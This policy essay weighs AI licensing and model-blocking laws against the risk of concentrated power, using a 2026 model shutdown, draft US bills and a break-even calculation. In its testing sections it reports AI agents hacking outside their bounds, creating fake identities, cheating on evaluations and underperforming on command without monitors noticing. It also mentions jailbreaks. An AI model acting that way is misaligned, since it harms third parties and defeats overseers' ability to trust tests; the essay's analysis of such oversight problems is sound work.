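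Even under a prohibition, somebody has to decide whom to investigate and what counts as a violation, and exceptions can bring licensing back. The MIRI draft would let the director-general exempt activities he or she considers safe, unless either country vetoes the exemption. A company that won an exemption for medical AI would have a privilege its competitors lacked. A prohibition might also depend on a disputed definition. A reader of *A Narrow Path* complained that its ban on AIs improving other AIs was too broad. ControlAI replied that the ban covers only systems "found via mathematical optimization," a small part of all AI activity. Another reader pointed out that such systems include ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI.

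A ban on new training would also protect the companies that already have the best models. The MIRI treaty would let people keep using existing AI, so a company that had trained a model with 10²⁶ operations could keep selling it while a newcomer was limited to 10²⁴. Better methods would normally help the newcomer catch up, but the treaty would ban much of the research that produces them. The market could stay closed for decades even though the same rule applied to everyone. A government could reduce this advantage by making the older companies sell rivals access to their models on fair terms.

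A prohibition is therefore better than licensing at preventing political favoritism, but it can restrict competition just as much, and it gives up more of the benefits of AI. It limits the concentration of power only if it applies to the military and the enforcers, since an exempt government would face no competition.

### The charge of authoritarianism

One critic called an earlier MIRI paper on halting AI an "unsettlingly authoritarian roadmap," according to a summary by morningstar-daemon in *Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia*. The critic opposes plans to track chips, build off-switches into them and gather them in central data centers, because corrupt officials could use the same system against the public. The critic's alternatives include open research, private certification, liability insurance and AI "guardians" that would protect individual users. The critic concedes that central control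 would work faster in a short-term crisis, a large concession if superintelligence could arrive suddenly.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse parts of their treaty. They reply that, on the current path, perhaps one to ten people would control a superintelligence with little public oversight, and its owners might gain unrivaled economic and military power. They argue that the treaty would prevent this and give countries time to create better institutions. They also suggest limiting the new powers to narrow purposes and requiring several parties to approve their use. They note that the US government already carries out extensive surveillance and inspects nuclear facilities, but these precedents will alarm some critics more than they reassure them.

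The comparison with a tiny group of rulers makes sense only if somebody can control a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think companies are not on track to learn how before they build one. If they are right, the likely alternative to the treaty is extinction. Someone who expects neither extinction nor rule by a tiny group would get little in return for accepting the surveillance and the research ban. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how likely superintelligence is and how soon it might come, so better rules for choosing a director-general wouldn't settle it.

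Mowshowitz takes a position between these, arguing that pre-approval may already be necessary for the leading companies' biggest models, provided the procedures are formal and hard to abuse. In 2026, as the White House was considering such a system, he wrote that "by default, it won't be implemented well." In his view, opponents had made it politically toxic even to discuss how to design a careful system, so officials would have to improvise one in a crisis. The shutdown of Fable and Mythos a few weeks later supports that prediction and is a reason to settle the rules for appointments, appeals and expiry dates before the next emergency.

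## Legal limits on the power to block a model

When the Commerce Department forced Fable and Mythos offline in June, the United States had no clear, public process for restricting a privately developed model, as the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* pointed out. In *Leviathan Waking*, Ball (2026) compared the United States to a country with a large drug industry, no FDA, and officials who had boasted that they would never license drugs. Ball now works for OpenAI, which would be subject to any such process; he announced the move around then, according to Page. Several members of Congress, and Anthropic itself, have since drafted laws that would let the government stop a dangerous model while limiting how officials use that power.

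### Safeguards and how they fail

When the criteria for blocking a model are published, a developer knows in advance what officials will check, and officials have a harder time inventing an objection to a company they dislike. When the law defines harm narrowly, officials can't cite, say, a chatbot's politics as a safety reason to block it. Both safeguards depend on their wording. The FCC's "public interest" standard, for example, is published but vague. A narrow definition also restricts only the reasons officials give, and the FCC's stated reason for reviewing ABC's licenses had nothing to do with speech. If lawmakers define harm too narrowly, officials may have no power over a danger that nobody foresaw.

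Deadlines stop officials from blocking a model just by not answering. But if silence counts as approval, an understaffed agency might let a dangerous model through by accident. If it counts as refusal, the deadline does little more than set when the company can go to court.

When officials give written reasons, a judge can check whether their action fits them. In the Pentagon dispute, Judge Rita Lin said at a hearing in March that the ban on Anthropic didn't appear to be "tailored to the stated national security concern," according to Bloomberg's *Judge Calls US Government Ban on Anthropic AI ‘Troubling’* (2026). She could make that comparison because the Pentagon had stated a concern. Six days after the June order, Duncan (2026) reported that the government had given no official explanation for it. House members of both parties were asking whether rival companies should expect similar treatment,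 Duncan also reported. Officials can defeat this safeguard by classifying their reasons or by writing the same vague paragraph every time.

Judicial review is the main protection against an order without a good basis, but its speed varies widely. Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March and won a preliminary injunction from Judge Lin on March 26, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). In the other half of the dispute, an appeals court declined in April to pause the Pentagon's action, although it thought the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm," according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The appeals court's decision came more than five months later.

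The Center for American Progress wants Congress to be able to override any restriction on a model, whatever law the president relies on. An override would protect a company that the courts were too slow or too deferential to help. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot cancel an executive action without giving the president a chance to veto the measure, so he could block an override. In 2019 both houses voted to end the national emergency that President Trump had declared over the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds it needed to overrule him.

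Expiry dates avoid the veto problem, because the power ends unless somebody acts. They work poorly when the official who used the power can also renew it. National emergencies expire after a year unless the president extends them, and presidents have kept extending the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. An order would be harder to prolong out of habit if it needed approval from a judge or Congress to continue.

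Conflict-of-interest rules are supposed to stop officials from favoring a company they own shares in or hope to work for. The main federal statute exempts the president, so it would not cover Conner's hypothetical president with a family investment.

If one office tests a model and another decides what to do about it, a politician who wants a particular answer has to contradict the testers openly. In 2011 the health secretary still overruled the FDA on emergency contraception, but the separation let a judge see that she had gone against the evidence. The separation is much less useful when the test results stay secret, as they did for Fable.

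Independent evaluators go further, because neither the government nor the developer does the testing. But they may still depend on whoever pays them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. Under the 2025 version of California's SB 813, private organizations would have certified AI developers, and certified developers would have had a defense in some lawsuits. This would have given developers good reason to look for a lenient certifier.

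### Commissioners after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress traditionally protected regulators from politics by putting several commissioners in charge and forbidding the president to fire them without cause. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that Congress can't protect members of the Federal Trade Commission this way. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court overruled a 1935 precedent that dozens of other commissions had relied on. In the majority's view, the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so he must be able to remove anyone who uses it.

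The Court didn't fully define executive power, but it included issuing binding rules, deciding cases inside an agency and suing private parties. A body that licensed AI developers would do most of these things. The president could therefore almost certainly fire members of ControlAI's proposed commission at will. On the same day, the Court kept the protection against removal for Federal Reserve governors because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition," which a new AI agency would lack.

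Congress can still set rules for how a commission makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service mentions quorums, which require a minimum number of members to be present, and supermajority votes. Suppose a commission has five seats, three held by the president's party, and needs four votes to act. At least one member of the other party would have to agree to any decision. The president could fire both of the other party's members, but the remaining three would be too few to act.

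If developers need the commission's permission, they all have to wait when it can't vote. If they may instead proceed unless it objects, nobody can stop a dangerous model. A president could therefore halt the whole industry or remove its oversight by firing two people, but he couldn't use the commission to punish one company. That makes the commission a real improvement on an agency he controls, though it would also respond more slowly to an emergency.

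Congress could also separate testing from the power to block models. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes Chief Justice John Roberts as writing that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions." An office that tested models and reported its findings to Congress might qualify, as long as it couldn't block them. Federal judges are the other officials a president can't fire, and Anthropic's draft relies on them.

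### What the drafts would allow

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House of Representatives with the Democrat Lori Trahan as co-author, would let developers release a model without approval. However, the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk." A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must have helped with a weapon, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.

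These numbers are less strict than they look because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk." Read literally, a present risk is enough, even if the disaster itself could be years away. An official could claim that many capable models meet this definition.

The Secretary could start with a provisional order, based only on a preliminary determination. It would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time. In each order, the Secretary would have to describe the danger, state what would end the order and, where possible, explain how the company could fix the problem.

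One provision gives the Secretary an incentive not to publish methods for making technical assessments. A final order must include an assessment only if the Secretary has published such methods, so a Secretary who never publishes any avoids the duty and keeps more discretion.

The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. An Under Secretary of Commerce would license the verifiers and check that they were independent of the AI industry. They would be much less independent of the government, because the Under Secretary could revoke a license after finding, for example, that technology had made a verifier's methods obsolete. This would shift some of the discretion that critics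 worry about from the licensing of developers to the licensing of verifiers.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarizes a private draft bill that Anthropic shared with members of Congress. The bill would take the final decision to block a model away from the executive branch. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The judge would need to find a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making orders to block a model difficult to obtain, because it has received one.

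The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US House bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require large AI companies to be able to shut their systems down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown only after an incident. Qualifying incidents include unintended conduct by an AI that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in damage. They also include a "loss-of-control scenario," in which an AI pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, a definition that could cover a trivial malfunction. Orders would have to be proportionate to the incident but would have no expiry date.

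The bill also excludes anything that happens during "structured testing." OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so the company could have argued that the bill didn't apply to one of the most serious incidents of the year. The government would have answered that a test stops being a test when the agents attack somebody else's computers, and the bill's text doesn't settle which reading is right.

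Less is known about the bill that senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators hadn't agreed on how much power to give the government or who should run the tests.

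### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The two House bills date from 23 July and had not left committee by late summer, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January will expire, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, but Trahan, one of its two authors, is rewriting it and may go ahead without the other, Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Her version would leave stricter state laws in place, while the original would override state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports. Lieu plans to keep pushing the Kill Switch Act, according to Crowell & Moring. In the Senate, Thune will lose his position as majority leader and Cruz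 his as committee chairman in January, which gives Klobuchar's party more say over the text they were negotiating. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported no consensus in early December on which ideas could make it into a final law.

A president also has a reason to veto any law that limits his power over AI. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives. If everyone votes, overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so Democrats would need the votes of 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives.

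### The June order under each draft

The order of 12 June is a useful test because it was sudden, gave the company few details, and ended before any court ruled on it. The export law behind the order also exempts such decisions from most of the usual rules for court review of agency actions. The drafts differ in which of these features they would have changed.

| | June letter | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | AI Kill Switch Act |
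|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could order a halt | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Homeland Security Secretary |
| What they had to show | Nothing in public | A preliminary case for imminent catastrophic risk | A near-term risk above the thresholds | An incident that had already occurred |
| Ordinary court review | Mostly excluded | After a final order | Before the halt | Right after the order |
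| What the public would learn | What Anthropic chose to publish | The official basis once a final order or a rescission came out | Probably the court filings, with some parts sealed | That an order existed, through notices to users |
| When the halt would end | When the Secretary decided | After 45 days, or renewable 90-day periods | Presumably when the judge decided | No set date |

Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could have acted just as quickly. He could have issued a provisional order without notice on the evening of 12 June, after writing down why the danger left no time for it. Congress would have received a copy of the order and its preliminary basis by 15 June. Anthropic could have asked for a hearing, and Lutnick could have chosen the hearing officer. At the hearing, the department would have had to hand over its evidence and justify the order.

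But the company would have had ten days to request that hearing, and the department another 30 to decide. If both had used all their time, the department would have decided on 22 July, and the provisional order would have lapsed on 27 July. Until the order became final, courts could have heard only a claim that the law itself, or the Secretary's authority under it, was unconstitutional. It isn't clear that a claim of retaliation against one company would qualify. The real shutdown lasted 19 days, so Lutnick could have imposed and lifted it without ordinary court review, though he would have had to publish his reasons for lifting it.

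It is unclear whether the danger met the bill's definition. Anthropic said that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. The definition covers weapons help that is "not publicly available," which favors Anthropic. But the bill's exception for public information applies only if a person could get the information from a source other than an AI model of this kind, which favors the government. A judge would have to decide which clause matters more.

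Lutnick might also have avoided the bill by giving a different reason for the restriction. The bill would be the only lawful way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but an official who gave another reason could still use the older export law. Lutnick reportedly mentioned foreign military intelligence officers. Anthropic could then have sued immediately, arguing that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of his real reason. The judge would have had to decide whether it was from a letter with no specific details.

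Anthropic's draft would have changed the outcome most. The department couldn't have halted the models by letter, and it would have had to explain to a judge how this jailbreak could lead to more than $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents disclosed by leading AI companies did that much harm. The department would therefore have had to rely on a prediction. If Anthropic was right that the flaws were minor, the department would probably have lost.

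Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security probably couldn't have acted. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but nothing in the public record shows that the model had caused damage or escaped control. An official might have argued that a jailbroken model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. If the department had acted on that argument, Anthropic could have asked it within 48 hours to reconsider and expected an answer five days later, or gone directly to an appeals court. But the bill doesn't limit other agencies, so Lutnick could still have sent the same letter.

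### How much speed the limits cost

Smith wrote in 2024 that speed may be the most important attribute of an AI regulator. The FRONTIER Act preserves almost all of that speed, because a provisional order takes effect as soon as the company receives it. But a mistaken order could last 45 days, or 12 percent of a model's time at the frontier if it stayed there for a year. The startup in the earlier comparison would lose $15 million in that time.

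Asking a judge before blocking a model might take a few hours in an obvious emergency and several days in a complicated case. How much the delay matters depends on the threat. Someone planning a biological attack also needs materials and practice, so two more days with the model might not help much, but criminals could break into thousands of computers in that time. The company can also act before the judge rules, since a developer that hosts its model can switch it off within hours, as Anthropic did in June. But a court order that arrives after a company has published the weights is too late to block the model.

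The Kill Switch Act slows officials the most, because they have to wait for an incident before they can act. If a model might help somebody start an epidemic, the first incident could be that epidemic.

Congress could keep the speed of a provisional order without the 45 days. US surveillance law lets the attorney general approve emergency wiretaps immediately, provided the government applies to a special court within seven days. Under a similar rule for AI, Commerce could have shut down Fable on 12 June but would have had to go before a judge by the 19th, 12 days before the actual shutdown ended. The surveillance court has rejected very few applications, which makes it a less encouraging precedent, but it usually hears only from the government. Under the AI rule, Anthropic could have presented its evidence about GPT-5.5 and asked Commerce to respond.

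## Comparing the concentration cost with the safety gain

Lastly, critics claim that the harm from concentrated power offsets whatever safety licensing adds. Some of that safety is available without a license, because governments and private firms already test many frontier models with the developers' cooperation. A license adds safety only when a company would otherwise refuse a test or ignore a bad result.

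### What outside testers have caught

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models under a voluntary system and can't block a release. AISI reports that its 2025 biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities. The next year, AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request in the test. According to The Decoder, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking how well the final version worked. An official with the power to block the release could have made OpenAI wait for that check, probably with little downside.

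Companies also fix problems and hold models back without being ordered to. OpenAI says it reproduced, fixed and retested the jailbreaks that people reported in GPT-5.6. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai, a Chinese developer, delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. But caution at one company may achieve little. Anthropic limited Mythos to a small group, while OpenAI sold the public GPT-5.5, which did about as well in AISI's hacking tests. A license could hold both companies to the same rule.

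OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was a harder case. Irregular, a security firm, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6, though it never broke into a fully hardened target. Other outside testers saw it attempt simulated supply-chain attacks, in which malicious code is slipped into software that other programs depend on. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that it also created fake identities. OpenAI's own tests had found Astra much better than GPT-5.6 at staying within its authorized targets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient for a public launch. They had the outside findings by then, so better detection wouldn't have changed the decision. Under a license, an official would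 have made that judgment, without a stake in the sales but perhaps with less knowledge of the safeguards.

A licensing body would also have to rely on tests that can mislead it. AISI found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that AISI also found a model may look less capable when testers give it a small computing budget. When OpenAI told Astra to deliberately do badly on a test, the model could do so without the monitors noticing. A pass is therefore weaker evidence than a fail, and a license that rests on a pass could give the public too much confidence.

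### Accidents before release

Several of the year's serious incidents, including the July break-in at Hugging Face, happened during testing. A license for public releases wouldn't have covered them, but a training license could have.

After the break-in, OpenAI isolated its tests more strictly and encrypted copies of its most capable models. It also set up monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a task, and it required alignment tests before employees could use a new model. A license could have required these precautions before the work began.

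A licensing office might have approved a company's plan for an unsafe test, since the expert government testers at AISI ran one themselves. In an exercise that ran seven models 122 times on simulated networks, AISI's agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations." Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) counts 19 such actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools, and OpenAI says nobody had told them what they could and couldn't do there. Requiring companies to test their models would also lead to more testing, and so to more chances for an accident of this kind.

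Britain hasn't ruled out mandatory testing before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). A law could require isolated test networks, enforced through inspections and fines, without requiring companies to get permission to train. A training license gives officials a say over research as well as products, so it is worth the extra danger only where a single violation could be disastrous.

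### How long a restriction holds back a capability

A license that binds a few companies keeps a capability scarce only until somebody outside the system publishes a model that has it. Researchers estimate this delay by asking how long ago the best closed models performed as well as the best open-weight models do now. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page from a research organization that tracks AI progress, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* give these estimates:

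| What was compared | Source | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, October 2025 | Epoch AI | About 3 months |
| General ability, January–May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Hacking, most of 2025 | AISI | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking, July 2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

The trend is unclear because AISI's gap narrowed while Epoch's general gap widened slightly. All these numbers are rough. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, points out that Epoch tests models in a simple standard setup without the coding tools that companies train them to use. AISI thinks its setup slightly understates what open models can do. It also warns that open developers may not repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made in April.

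Defenders can use the lag to prepare, but only if they have access to the closed model. If the United States delays a public release by three months and gives software companies access in the meantime, those companies get three extra months to work on their defenses. If it instead delays training by three months, nobody gets the model early, and a four-month lead over Chinese developers shrinks to one month unless they slow down too. Delaying the release while giving defenders early access therefore seems clearly better for security than delaying training, at least while foreign developers are outside the system.

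Even then, a few months may not be enough. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on six versions of Firefox by studying fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. Finding flaws early helps little if attackers can learn about them from the published fix before users have installed it.

Open models help defenders as well. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face defended itself against OpenAI's agents with an earlier open model from Z.ai. A critic quoted in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

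Approval would matter most just before a company publishes a model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. In July the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 before the Chinese company Moonshot's planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well behind the leading models at hacking. If the model had been dangerous, neither government could have used a domestic license to stop Moonshot. The White House's own review reportedly doesn't cover open models so far.

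### The vulnerable world argument

A few months' delay looks inadequate if some future capability would be catastrophic once widespread. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explores this possibility in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and gray ones, which are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons are hard to make because they need rare materials and large facilities. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one by passing an electric current through metal between sheets of glass.

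Among billions of people, a few would use such a weapon even if it killed them too. The police can't watch everybody closely enough to stop them all, and no world authority can make every country try. Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless these conditions change, but he leaves open whether this is true.

The risk depends heavily on how many people have access. Suppose each person who has the technology has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe with it in a given year. With 1,000 such people, the yearly risk is about 0.1 percent. With a million, it is 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 63 percent. This difference is the best reply to Howard's point that most people are not malicious, since that could be true in both cases.

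Bostrom thinks the most general protections would be extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones that alerts officers to suspicious behavior. But he warns that a system that could readily be used for totalitarian rule is dangerous even if nobody intends to use it that way.

Some critics, including Buterin, Narayanan and Kapoor, think better defenses can reduce a technology's danger after it is invented. The physicist David Deutsch had already argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that open societies protect themselves best by creating knowledge faster than their enemies. Bostrom also favors developing protective technologies first, so the disagreement is about whether they would always be ready in time. It is hard to see what defense would be ready in time against the glass-and-metal bomb.

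Other critics fear the safeguards against AI more than the dangers they are meant to prevent. In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand years. He lowered this to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raised it to 25 percent if only one country is left. Caplan says these are guesses, but they suggest that a world authority would be far more dangerous than a licensing agency in one country.

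National licensing does not fit Bostrom's argument well. If an open model with a black-ball capability appears six months after the closed one, licensing has postponed the disaster by six months. Preventing it would take something like the treaties described earlier, with much more surveillance. If no such capability exists, the case for central control is much weaker. The argument supports ordinary licensing mainly as a way to gain time, and only if people use that time to build defenses or reach an agreement.

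### A break-even calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that licensing lowers the chance of a catastrophe caused by accident or misuse from 5 percent to 4 percent, and raises the chance of a lasting seizure of power from 1 percent to 1.5 percent. If a catastrophe counts as 1 unit of harm and a seizure as *k* units, licensing prevents 0.01 units of expected harm and adds 0.005*k*. It is worthwhile if a seizure is less than twice as bad as a catastrophe (*k* < 2).

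The starting levels of 5 and 1 percent don't affect the answer. Only the changes do, and the break-even value of *k* is the fall in one risk divided by the rise in the other:

| Fall in catastrophe risk | Seizure risk rises 0.1 points | Rises 0.5 points | Rises 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 points | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 point | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 points | 20 | 4 | 2 |

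Licensing also delays useful products and costs money. If those losses were as bad as 0.2 points of catastrophe risk, the break-even value in the original example would fall from 2 to 1.6. If licensing also made a coup harder, as it does in some versions of the capture model, both risks would fall and there would be no trade-off.

Published estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe vary widely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, reported a median chance of 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording, of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting events, gave 0.38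 percent. If licensing removed a fifth of the risk, as in the example, the experts' risk would fall by 0.6 points and the superforecasters' by 0.076 points. If it also raised the risk of a seizure of power by 0.5 points, the license would be worthwhile on the experts' estimate only if a lasting dictatorship were less than 1.2 times as bad as extinction, and on the superforecasters' only if it were less than about 0.15 times as bad.

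There is less evidence on how much licensing would change either risk. The closest estimate of the safety gain probably comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of AI and biological risk. Its experts put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a difficult test. They thought the chance would fall to 0.4 percent if such models stayed closed and well protected and DNA suppliers had to screen their orders. But the estimate combines these two measures, and screening DNA orders doesn't require an AI license.

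Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much licensing would raise the chance of a seizure of power. The historical cases make some abuse likely, but a president threatening a broadcaster is not a permanent seizure of power. An estimate of 0.5 or 0.05 percentage points would be mostly a guess, and the choice between them can change the break-even value tenfold.

### Disagreements about facts and values

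Much of this dispute is about facts, such as how often a test catches something the company would have ignored, how soon open models will catch up, and whether courts would restrain a president who misused the power. Better evidence could narrow these disagreements, though it may not arrive before the decision is made. A licensing body could help by publishing each decision to delay a model, along with what the testers found and whether the danger later turned out to be real.

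The value of *k* depends more on what people care about. A person who thinks mainly of future generations may consider extinction far worse than a dictatorship, which its victims might eventually overthrow. Someone who expects AI to make a dictatorship permanent and cruel might reasonably think it worse than extinction. Their disagreement is partly factual, because it depends on how long the regime would last.

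The comparison also depends on which catastrophe the license is meant to prevent. Many people would consider permanent tyranny over a large country much more than twice as bad as an epidemic that killed 100,000 people. With *k* at 10, the license in the example would do more harm than good. The case for accepting a serious risk of tyranny therefore depends mostly on disasters that could kill a large part of humanity.

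The calculation leaves out some objections. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to restrictions based on contested beliefs applies even if the expected benefits look favorable. Others think a government is more to blame for a tyranny it makes possible than for an attack it fails to prevent. Someone who holds either view could accept every number in the example and still reject the license.

People with quite different values can agree on a license if it is hard enough to abuse. If a requirement to convince a judge cut the added risk of a seizure from 0.5 points to 0.1 and kept the whole safety gain, the break-even value would rise from 2 to 10. Someone who thinks tyranny is five times as bad as the catastrophe would then accept the license with this requirement but reject it without.
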